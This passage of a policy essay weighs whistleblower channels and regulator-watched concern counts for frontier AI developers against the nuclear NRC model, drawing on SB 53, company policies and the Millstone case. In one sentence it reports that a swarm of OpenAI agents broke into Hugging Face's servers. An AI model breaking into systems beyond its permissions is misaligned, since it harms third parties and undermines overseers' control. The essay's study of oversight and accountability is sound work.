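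SB 53 also does not require the Attorney General to keep the evaluator's name confidential. The NRC's promises to keep workers' names confidential have many exceptions, but workers can at least read those exceptions before they call.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report these dangers and violations anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

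The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a concern, as one tried to do with the transmitter finding at Millstone. But it could also reveal who the evaluator is. Suppose a senior executive approved the pathogen tests that she called inadequate. She has not accused him of wrongdoing, so the company must show him her report within three months. If only four people worked on the tests, he can probably guess who wrote it. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, the act doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

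The legislature did not define "reasonable" either. A company could have its own lawyers run the channel, although they owe their duty to the company, not the person reporting. The monthly updates may also be too slow for this industry. If a release is a week away, the evaluator's first update could arrive after the public has the model.

SB 53 lets an employee use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but it protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. The Institute points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under the act if her manager punished her.

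### If the company retaliates

An employee who loses her job over a protected report can sue. She must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

The employee can also ask the court for a temporary order, which could reinstate her while the case continues. The court has to consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding whether to grant the order, and an appeal does not suspend it. Such an order could partly serve the same purpose as the holding period that the NRC proposed in 1997, but the employee has to go to court to get one.

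The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, according to the Institute. The smallest company that counts as large takes in about that much revenue in ten minutes. Breaking the act's publishing and reporting rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A lawsuit and its publicity would probably worry a company much more than the retaliation fine.

### What California will publish

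From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees the office has reviewed. The office must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or an employee's confidentiality. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

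The act doesn't require a breakdown by company. Publishing one would require care, because a count of one or two at a small developer might identify somebody. But a statewide total can hide a serious problem at one company, as the NRC's falling national total did at St. Lucie in 2024.

The total will also omit concerns that employees raised only with their employers, so a low total will be as hard to interpret as a low allegation count at a nuclear plant.

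### Other states, Europe and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors, and it protects people who report a danger to public health even if nobody has broken a law, according to the Institute. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that large developers will then have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This should help employees indirectly, because they can report breaches of these new duties. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the auditors interview staff, employees will have another outsider to talk to.

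In the European Union, people can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to its AI Office through an online tool. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects far more people than SB 53 does. In an appendix to its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among those protected. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the media, for example if the company and the authorities did not act in time, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A contractor who tests models in the EU may therefore have more protection than one in California.

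US federal law has no comparable statute for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and MeriTalk reported that a companion bill would follow in the House. Grassley argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter current and former employees from going to the government, according to Capitol Releases' *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. But as of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no action on the bill since its referral to that committee on the day it was introduced.

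| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with the authority to act |
| California's general law | All employees | A violation of any law | A government agency, or a manager or colleague with the authority to act |
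| EU directive, as OpenAI describes it | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | A breach of the EU laws it covers | The company, a national or EU authority, and sometimes the public |
| Federal bill (not passed) | Current and former AI workers | A security or safety failure | Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers |

### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

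OpenAI's policy, revised on 12 January 2026, covers contractors and interns as well as employees. Staff can take an AI safety concern to their colleagues, to the company's Compliance team, or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous line that OpenAI launched in April 2024 and Compliance manages. The company says it can exchange messages with anonymous users through the line but has no access to metadata that would identify them. If staff believe this, it addresses the fear that operators at St. Lucie had about their IP addresses.

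OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. If someone reports fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those involving retaliation, the company may check 30 to 45 days later whether that person has faced retaliation for the report.

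The evaluator's doubt about the pathogen tests would probably count as an AI safety concern. Compliance would review it with experts, but OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. The reviewers try to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it. OpenAI's policy is to message an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but it sets no deadline.

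OpenAI has a fair argument for this approach. Safety decisions at an AI company often involve honest disagreement, and an investigator looking for someone to blame could make colleagues less willing to discuss them. But a review of who made a decision may never settle whether it was right. In the nuclear example, such a review would check whether the proper manager had approved the friction value, but not whether the value was correct. The evaluator's best hope is that the reviewers treat weak tests as a lack of information.

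The distinction could also be hard to apply. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, as an example of an AI safety concern. But under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law by not following its published framework, and OpenAI classes violations of AI safety law as misconduct. The same lapse could therefore lead to a formal investigation or a review, depending on how Compliance classifies it. SB 53 would also entitle a covered employee to monthly updates. The policy doesn't mention these for AI safety concerns, though OpenAI may send them anyway.

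OpenAI's definition of retaliation is broader than the NRC's in one way, because it includes deliberately isolating someone. An employee treated the way George Galatis said his colleagues treated him might therefore have a case under company rules. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Paul Blanch's treatment included a bad review, and a case like his would depend largely on who decides whether the feedback was honest.

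Employees can go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI's policy names the Attorney General's hotline. Leaking confidential information to the media counts as misconduct. The policy does not commit the company to publishing how many concerns staff raise or how it resolves them.

### What other companies have made public

Most of OpenAI's competitors have disclosed less. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published companies' answers to a survey on whistleblowing. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies that were not public, while the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that an earlier edition of the institute's safety index also found no public policy at Google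 DeepMind or Mistral.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and it has since done so. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for employees: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. An evaluator there could report the weak tests anonymously if the tests broke one of those commitments. If they were merely poor practice, the forum might be the more natural place to raise them, but it may not be anonymous.

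In answers to a survey, Anthropic also described its confidentiality measures and its protection for people who report externally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). But a company's account of its own safeguards is weaker evidence than the experience of people who have used them.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for companies to publish these policies, judged OpenAI's the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. OpenAI had revised it after AIWI and other experts reviewed the 2024 version and sent the company their findings. Publishing the policy evidently helped outsiders find gaps in it. The ranking is less impressive because so few competitors had published anything. AIWI also assessed how open Anthropic had been about its policy and results, but cautioned that it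 was not judging the quality of the system, the company's culture or any past retaliation.

Northeast Utilities also had a concerns program, but it was ineffective. A reader can spot an obvious fault in an AI company's policy, such as the lack of an anonymous channel, but someone has to review actual cases to learn whether employees use the company's channels and get answers.

### What the White House commitments leave out

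The federal government has asked the largest developers for new safety controls, but the published commitments do not mention employee concerns. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them.

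In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The evaluator might be on the internal team, and then her doubts could reach the board through the team's reports. But neither the accord nor the deadlines give her a right to speak to the auditor or the committee herself, and neither requires the auditor to examine how the company treats people who raise concerns. An auditor could find the controls in good order without talking to her. Little Harbor's reports on Millstone went directly to the NRC, whereas these auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

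The administration has also told the companies to report incidents in which models behave in unintended ways, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports are useful, but they come after an incident, and the evaluator is trying to report a weakness in the tests before one happens.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented pressure on AI employees to keep quiet was on people leaving OpenAI. The company asked them to sign agreements and had a policy of threatening to take back stock options from those who did not cooperate. Chief executive Sam Altman had to retreat from the policy in 2024 after it became public, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

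That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. They said workers could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower compensation. One told the Washington Post that the contracts "sent a message" against talking to regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

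The threat to the stock options is strong evidence because it did not depend on one employee's account of a manager's motives, and because OpenAI dropped the threat. The threat could have discouraged people even if the company never carried it out. The complaint to the regulator is an allegation, but an official could check it by reading the contracts. Northeast Utilities' severance terms in 1996 put similar pressure on the workers it laid off.

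The rules on raising safety concerns at AI companies have improved. OpenAI tells staff that they can always go to outside authorities, and SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Anthropic, which had also used non-disparagement agreements, has said it will not enforce them against anyone who wants to raise safety concerns about the company. These changes do not show how many people kept a safety concern to themselves, or whether OpenAI's staff feel freer to speak now.

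### What letters and surveys can show

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". About half of them withheld their names. The signers asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. They also asked for protection for people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. OpenAI replied that employees could already raise concerns at question sessions with the board, at leaders' office hours and through an anonymous hotline, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

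Some signers withheld their names, which suggests that they expected trouble if they identified themselves. But people who sign such a letter are not typical of their colleagues, and there were too few signers to show how common the fear was. The letter's proposals have since had mixed results. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel and to share the reports with directors, but it does not protect employees for going public.

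Two years later, in July 2026, a larger group of more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures show that many employees were willing to take a position on a sensitive subject.

They are weaker evidence that the same people would report a fault at their own company. The letter was a general request to the government, not an accusation that a particular manager had approved bad tests. It may also have carried little risk, since the heads of the companies were suggesting a slower pace by September, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Millstone employees' petition supporting their managers was similarly poor evidence of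 whether those employees would report a faulty valve.

A good survey would be more useful than either letter. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, which is plausible, particularly at companies that keep their policies private. But "many" could mean a tenth of the workforce or most of it, and the employees a campaign group reaches may be more worried than their colleagues. An employee who has never read the policy might also be willing to tell her manager that a test is too weak. To measure fear, researchers would need to ask randomly chosen staff from each team what concerns they had held back, as NRC inspectors try to do at plants that worry them.

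### What a regulator could not find out

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law doesn't require developers to send the state any figures on employee concerns.

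The Attorney General might be able to demand records while investigating a suspected violation. Without one, no US regulator has a routine way to learn:

- how many safety concerns employees and contractors raised inside each company, and through which channels
- which teams the concerns came from, and how many were anonymous
- how long the company took to answer, and how often it agreed
- whether the people who raised them were later dismissed, moved or given worse reviews
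- how many departing employees signed agreements that limit what they can say
- what a random sample of staff would tell an outsider in confidence

The first of these would matter most for the comparison of internal and external concerns that NRC staff proposed in 1997. Executives at an AI company know roughly how many concerns come through their own channels, and the Attorney General knows how many reports the office has received, but neither knows the other's number or has to share its own. A company could therefore lose its employees' trust, as Northeast Utilities did, without anyone seeing that a growing share of concerns was going outside the company.

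## What a concerns channel watched by a regulator would look like for AI

If a regulator knew how many concerns an AI company's employees raised inside the company and how many they took outside, it could notice when employees stopped trusting the company. But neither number means much unless employees know what they can report, have someone credible to tell and can speak without damaging their careers. An AI version of the nuclear system would have to provide all of this. Bills, company plans and academic papers already include some of these parts, but none of the proposals described below includes all of them.

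### What counts as a concern

The NRC's low bar for what counts as an allegation works for the valve engineer because the plant's safety documents specify what the valve must do. AI developers have few agreed technical standards, so if the evaluator calls her company's pathogen tests inadequate, her manager can reasonably ask which standard they fail to meet.

A reportable concern could be an employee's good-faith claim that a test, safeguard or decision does not support what the company says, or is about to say, about a model's safety. For example, she could report that the company is about to call a model unable to help make a pathogen, and that testing it a few times on each task is too little to show this. She wouldn't have to estimate how many people the model could help kill. The definition should also cover retaliation and chilling effects, but exclude pay disputes and general opinions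 about how fast the industry should move.

A company could get around this definition by making only vague claims. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers regularly publish reports on their overall risks, which would give employees more specific statements to check.

Whistleblower proposals tend to use a higher threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends protecting anyone who in good faith reports what they believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The institute's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) urged California's policy advisers to consider a similar approach. Senator Grassley's federal bill uses the same standard, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On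 Its First Try* (2026). They report that he and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

Courts are familiar with this standard, but it is too high for deciding which concerns the channel accepts. Some serious concerns look minor at first, as George Galatis's did at Millstone. The law should protect anyone who uses the channel in good faith and apply the higher standard only to people who take their concerns elsewhere, such as to Congress.

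Incident-reporting schemes start later than a concerns channel, which could take an employee's doubt about a weak test before there is any event to report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting after a model's release. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a recommendation that developers decide in advance which types of events they must report.

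### An internal program outside the research chain

Each developer would need its own version of a plant's employee concerns program (ECP), with staff who don't answer to anyone responsible for building or releasing models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) suggests a similar arrangement, in which internal auditors would report to the board, serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers and advise them on how to protect themselves.

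The biggest change from the nuclear system would be that the program has to work faster, because the evaluator's company plans to release its model in a week. If a concern affects a planned release, the program should be able to require an answer before the release goes ahead. Either researchers from another team would rerun the disputed test, or a named executive would explain in writing why the company is releasing the model without a rerun.

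*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes further and recommends safety organizations that can delay or halt a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. That would protect the public better when the concern is right. But if the ECP had this power, it would have to settle technical disputes itself, and employees with small doubts might keep quiet for fear of stopping a launch by mistake. A written decision is easier to start with, and the board and the regulator can check it later.

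The company should pay ECP staff in cash, because shares would give them a stake in the release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) applies this principle to outside evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Employees also need to find out whether their concern made a difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework lets staff request a summary of a model's test results and the internal safety group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The evaluator could use such a summary to check whether anyone had told the decision-makers about the weak tests.

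### Someone outside to talk to

A nuclear worker can walk up to a resident inspector. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works in the company's offices. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having embedded evaluators in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said they would have ongoing, "employee-like" access, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

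By 20 October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees, but that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

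Embedded evaluators could become part of a concerns channel if they had the right to pass any concern to the government unedited. Millstone's outside monitor had to send its reports to the company and the NRC at the same time, and the same rule would work for embedded evaluators.

Employees would also need legal protection for talking to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for METR, which was investigating how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Another, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside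 safety organizations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026). Koch, who runs the campaign group AIWI, wrote that commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had chilled open disagreement about safety.

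Neither side has published enough to settle who is right. OpenAI may have had a proper reason, since a company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets. But colleagues who believe the researchers' account now have a reason to avoid outside evaluators, and an embedded evaluator is of little use if employees won't talk to her. A clearer rule would help both sides. It would let any employee tell an embedded evaluator anything relevant to safety, and make the evaluator responsible for keeping it secret.

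### Protecting a name on a team of four

Even with precautions like the NRC's, the subject of a report may be enough to identify its author in a small AI team.

A regulator could hide the report by asking for more records than it needs. If it requests the records of five pathogen tests, each run by a different team of four, suspicion falls on 20 people instead of the four who worked on the test in question. It would be better to request batches of test records every quarter, so that a request would not suggest a complaint. These extra requests take time, and they won't protect an employee who argued with her manager about the same test last week. The employee who reports a concern should be able to decide whether the regulator contacts the company, unless the danger is immediate.

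The company's own reporting needs a similar safeguard. Directors could see the full concern, while executives who approved the test would see only the technical question. The law should also forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. An outside organization should run the reporting system, since employees may suspect a company system of tracking them, as happened at St. Lucie.

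### Counts from inside and outside

An AI regulator could require developers from the start to report internal counts of concerns, which the NRC has apparently never collected routinely. Every quarter, each developer would report how many concerns it had received, which teams they came from, whether employees or contractors raised them, how long it took to answer them, and the size of each team. The regulator would use the same definition to count the concerns it received directly. It could publish yearly totals for each company and keep the team figures confidential.

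Existing proposals offer little support for this part. California's yearly summaries will include only the number of concerns raised outside the company, and none of Amodei's five principles deals specifically with employees' concerns.

### One developer, three sets of numbers

Suppose a developer with 600 employees records 60 internal concerns in its first year under this system, and the regulator receives 3. The second year could go one of two ways.

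| | Internal concerns | Reports to the regulator | Total | Share going outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 60 | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| Year two, version A | 20 | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Year two, version B | 20 | 1 | 21 | 5% |

In version A, reports to the regulator quadrupled while internal concerns fell by two-thirds. The most likely explanation is displacement, meaning that employees stopped trusting the company's program and went to the regulator instead, as they did at Millstone. Chance is an unlikely cause, because if nothing had changed and reports arrived independently, 12 or more of the 15 reports over two years would fall in the second year only about one time in 57. But one bad launch could have prompted several people to call, so the regulator should read the reports before concluding anything. The best evidence of displacement would be reports from people who had already tried the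 internal program.

But displacement can't explain the whole drop in internal concerns in version A. Internal concerns fell by 40 and outside reports rose by 9, so at most 9 of the missing concerns moved to the regulator. The company may have fixed the problems behind the other 31, or some employees may have given up on both channels.

Version B looks calmer, and a rule based on the outside share would miss it, because the ratio of internal concerns to outside reports is 20 to 1 in both years. The fall from 3 outside reports to 1 is almost no evidence of a change, because at least three of four reports would fall in the first year by chance about three times in ten. The fall from 60 internal concerns to 20 is much too large to be due to chance.

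That drop in reported concerns could mean that problems are being fixed. A new program often collects old grievances, and its numbers drop once it has worked through them. Supervisors may also have started settling concerns before anyone needed the program. But the totals would be the same if employees had become afraid to report concerns, for instance because the company dismissed a well-known complainer in the spring.

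The regulator could use the team figures to decide where to look. Suppose the 12 people who test for biological risks raised 25 concerns in the first year and only 2 in the second. That team accounts for 23 of the 40 missing concerns. A random sample of 30 employees from the whole company would miss the team entirely more than half the time. If three team members were frightened but willing to admit it, interviewers who picked four of the 12 at random would miss all three about one time in four. Interviewing all 12 avoids this and doesn't single out anyone who complained. The interviews would take six hours at half an hour each, the time the NRC once allotted in a draft procedure.

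Interviewers could ask each person what happened to the last concern they raised, whether they had held any back since, and whether they knew anyone who regretted speaking up. If the company had fixed the problem, team members should be able to describe results, such as tests rerun with more attempts, and would probably still be arguing with their supervisor about something new. If they remembered the concerns but no results, or described a colleague who lost a bonus, they would more likely have stopped speaking up. The answer may differ between teams, so a good result from the security team shouldn't reassure anyone about the biological testing team.

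### When to interview

The NRC compares plants with the industry median. A median would be of little use with only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an AI regulator would have to compare each company with its own past. It could start interviews when the share of concerns taken outside the company doubles or the number raised internally halves, with a minimum number of reports so that a change from one to two doesn't count. The dismissal of an employee soon after they raised a concern would also be a good reason to start interviews.

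Because there are so few companies, a regulator could interview a few randomly chosen teams at every developer each year, whatever the counts. Without those interviews, it could miss a company where both counts had been low from the beginning.

Outsiders have already interviewed AI company staff for other purposes. METR used interviews with key Anthropic employees as evidence when it reviewed the company's 2025 pilot risk report. Key employees are the right people to ask about technical evidence, but to learn whether staff are afraid to raise concerns, interviewers should choose whom to interview themselves and include junior staff and contractors.

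### Oversight with a real sanction

If interviews revealed a chilled team, the regulator could first send the company a public letter requiring a sworn reply, as the NRC does. If the problem continued, the regulator could order the company to pay for an outside monitor that the regulator had approved. The order should include criteria for ending the oversight, because the vague standard in Millstone's order led to a dispute over when to close it.

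Unlike Millstone's owner, AI developers in the United States have no operating licence for a regulator to withhold. The closest substitute in current proposals is a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei has proposed such an agency, patterned on aviation's safety regulator. Because his proposal concerns dangerous models, the agency might not be able to act against a company merely because its employees were afraid to raise concerns.

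A regulator deciding whether a model is safe has good reason to consider whether the developer's employees can raise concerns, because it will rely heavily on the developer's tests. If the people who run those tests are afraid to report bad results, the regulator can't trust the results it gets. It could refuse to accept the tests until someone independent had repeated them, which would delay the release. That is a narrower sanction than closing a company, so officials might actually use it.

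Such a delay would hurt less than Millstone's shutdown in one respect, because the company could keep selling its existing models. But a few weeks can matter a lot to a company racing its competitors. The hold should also cover use of the new model inside the company. Otherwise the developer could use an inadequately tested model for its own research during the delay.

### Where the nuclear analogy weakens

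David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made the nuclear comparison when he resigned in October 2026. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted AI firms to copy the layers of backup and slow, careful planning that keep one human mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He may be right about the engineering, but a concerns channel depends on some conditions that nuclear plants have and AI companies don't.

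The lack of an operating licence for AI developers affects a regulator's access as well as its sanctions. Nuclear plants have to accept inspectors and keep detailed records in order to operate, but an AI regulator would need a new law before it could insist on entering a company's building or seeing its internal counts.

Staff also turn over faster. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson says that after three and a half years at OpenAI he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Rapid hiring could explain much of that, even if few people had left. Either way, the people a regulator interviews one year may be largely different from those it interviewed two years before, and a rise in confidence might only mean that the doubters have left. A frightened employee may also find it easier to leave than to complain.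 The regulator should offer a confidential interview to everyone who leaves a safety-related team.

Many AI employees have a large part of their savings in company shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing his equity when he left OpenAI without agreeing not to criticize it. Gantt, a Harvard law student, estimates that the equity was worth about $1.7 million. Back pay, a standard remedy for nuclear workers, would not cover such a loss. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the current federal bills treat taking back equity as retaliation, and they propose one sentence to settle the question.

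That sentence would deal with deliberate punishment, but an evaluator with a million dollars in shares may also lose money if her concern delays a release, and so may the colleagues whose support she needs. At Millstone, the threat to jobs was enough to turn a colleague against Galatis. No law against retaliation can remove this pressure, though companies could reduce it by paying testers more in cash and less in shares.

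Disclosing trade secrets adds a legal risk. Federal law gives people immunity for confidentially disclosing a trade secret to the government solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The evaluator suspects a danger but perhaps not a violation, so she may not have that immunity. Grassley's bill would let AI employees share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies, but not with the public, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*.

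The most difficult problem is proving that a concern is correct. At a nuclear plant, an inspector can look up friction data and calculate whether the valve will close. With AI, two competent evaluators can disagree about how many attempts a model should get in a test, and rerunning the test may not settle what a determined attacker could do after release. A regulator would probably substantiate fewer concerns outright, but it could still check whether the right people had considered a concern, what they decided, and whether the person who raised it suffered for it.

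*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". Millstone showed that this is also true of nuclear plants. A channel gives people somewhere to speak, but whether they use it depends mainly on what they see happen to others who speak up.

### Leaks, floods and other objections

AI companies can reasonably worry about leaks. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone misuse it. Protecting only reports to a designated office that can store them securely would reduce both risks. Most reports wouldn't contain the most valuable secrets anyway. The evaluator, for example, has to reveal how many attempts the testers made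 but not how the model works. Transformer suggests that good channels could make employees less likely to take their documents elsewhere, which is plausible, especially if employees get quick answers.

The regulator might also receive many minor or personal complaints, but the likely numbers seem manageable. If six developers each produced as many outside reports as version A, the regulator would get 72 a year, compared with the 261 allegations the NRC received in 2024. Someone should still read the complaints that look like ordinary workplace disputes, because a bad performance review may turn out to involve retaliation. Minor reports can also be useful together, since ten small doubts about the same type of test could reveal a fault that none of them would show alone. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recommends anonymous, no-fault reporting like that in American aviation,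 where the purpose is to learn about weaknesses in the whole system.

Managers could manipulate the counts. In version A, logging 40 trivial questions as concerns would raise the internal total back to 60 and cut the outside share from 38 percent to 17 percent. Interviewers could catch this by reading a sample of the files. To find real concerns that a manager left out, they could ask employees which concerns they had raised that year and look for them in the company's records. As with nuclear plants, the regulator should use the counts only to decide whom to interview.

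Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims about their urgent need for energy have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety methods, while governments reduce those regulators' independence. AI Now is a critic of the industry, but Executive Order 14300 shows that a president can order sweeping changes even at an agency as old as the NRC. Automatic triggers would not stop a government that wanted to weaken the system, but they would help somewhat, because officials would have to hold interviews when the numbers crossed a set threshold and publish how many they had held.

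Small firms can fairly object to the cost of the full design, but cost is a weak objection to a simpler version. A company of 20 people can hardly offer anonymity internally, so a shared outside hotline would be cheaper and safer for its staff. Covering contractors also adds costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may need additional reporting channels and legal frameworks to do so, but a shared hotline could serve contractors as well. Large developers can easily afford the rest of the design, since a hundred half-hour interviews would take 50 hours of their employees' time.

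### Who should run it

A government regulator could demand records, enforce protection for employees and hold back a model's release, and a company couldn't end the regulator's access by cancelling a contract. But legislators would have to give the regulator these powers, and it would have to compete with AI companies for people who can judge a test. The Institute for Law & AI recommends an agency with experience handling sensitive AI information and names the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as a possible choice.

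A private body could start sooner, and METR already has staff inside one developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an employee who wanted to report her manager might wonder whether he had friends at METR.

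Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority, while METR has only an agreement with Anthropic.

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent work. A commercial evaluator with that much invested has a reason to keep its client happy. An industry body funded by all the developers would depend less on any one company, but it might still hesitate to embarrass the members that supplied most of its budget.

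The best arrangement is probably for a private body to start and a government regulator to take over the parts that need legal force. The private body could agree on a common definition of a concern, collect internal counts and interview randomly chosen teams at companies that consent. It could also tell employees what they are allowed to report. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for lab staff, already summarizes the Californian and European rules. The body's contract should let it disclose, without the company's approval, how many interviews it requested, how many the company refused, and whether the company has ended its access.

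California's Attorney General could start as well. The office could publish its own rules for protecting names, ask each large developer to volunteer its internal count, and report which ones did. Legislators would then need to protect conversations with embedded evaluators and give a regulator the power to order oversight and delay a release. Until they do, a private body that found a frightened team could only recommend changes, as reviewers at Millstone did for years.
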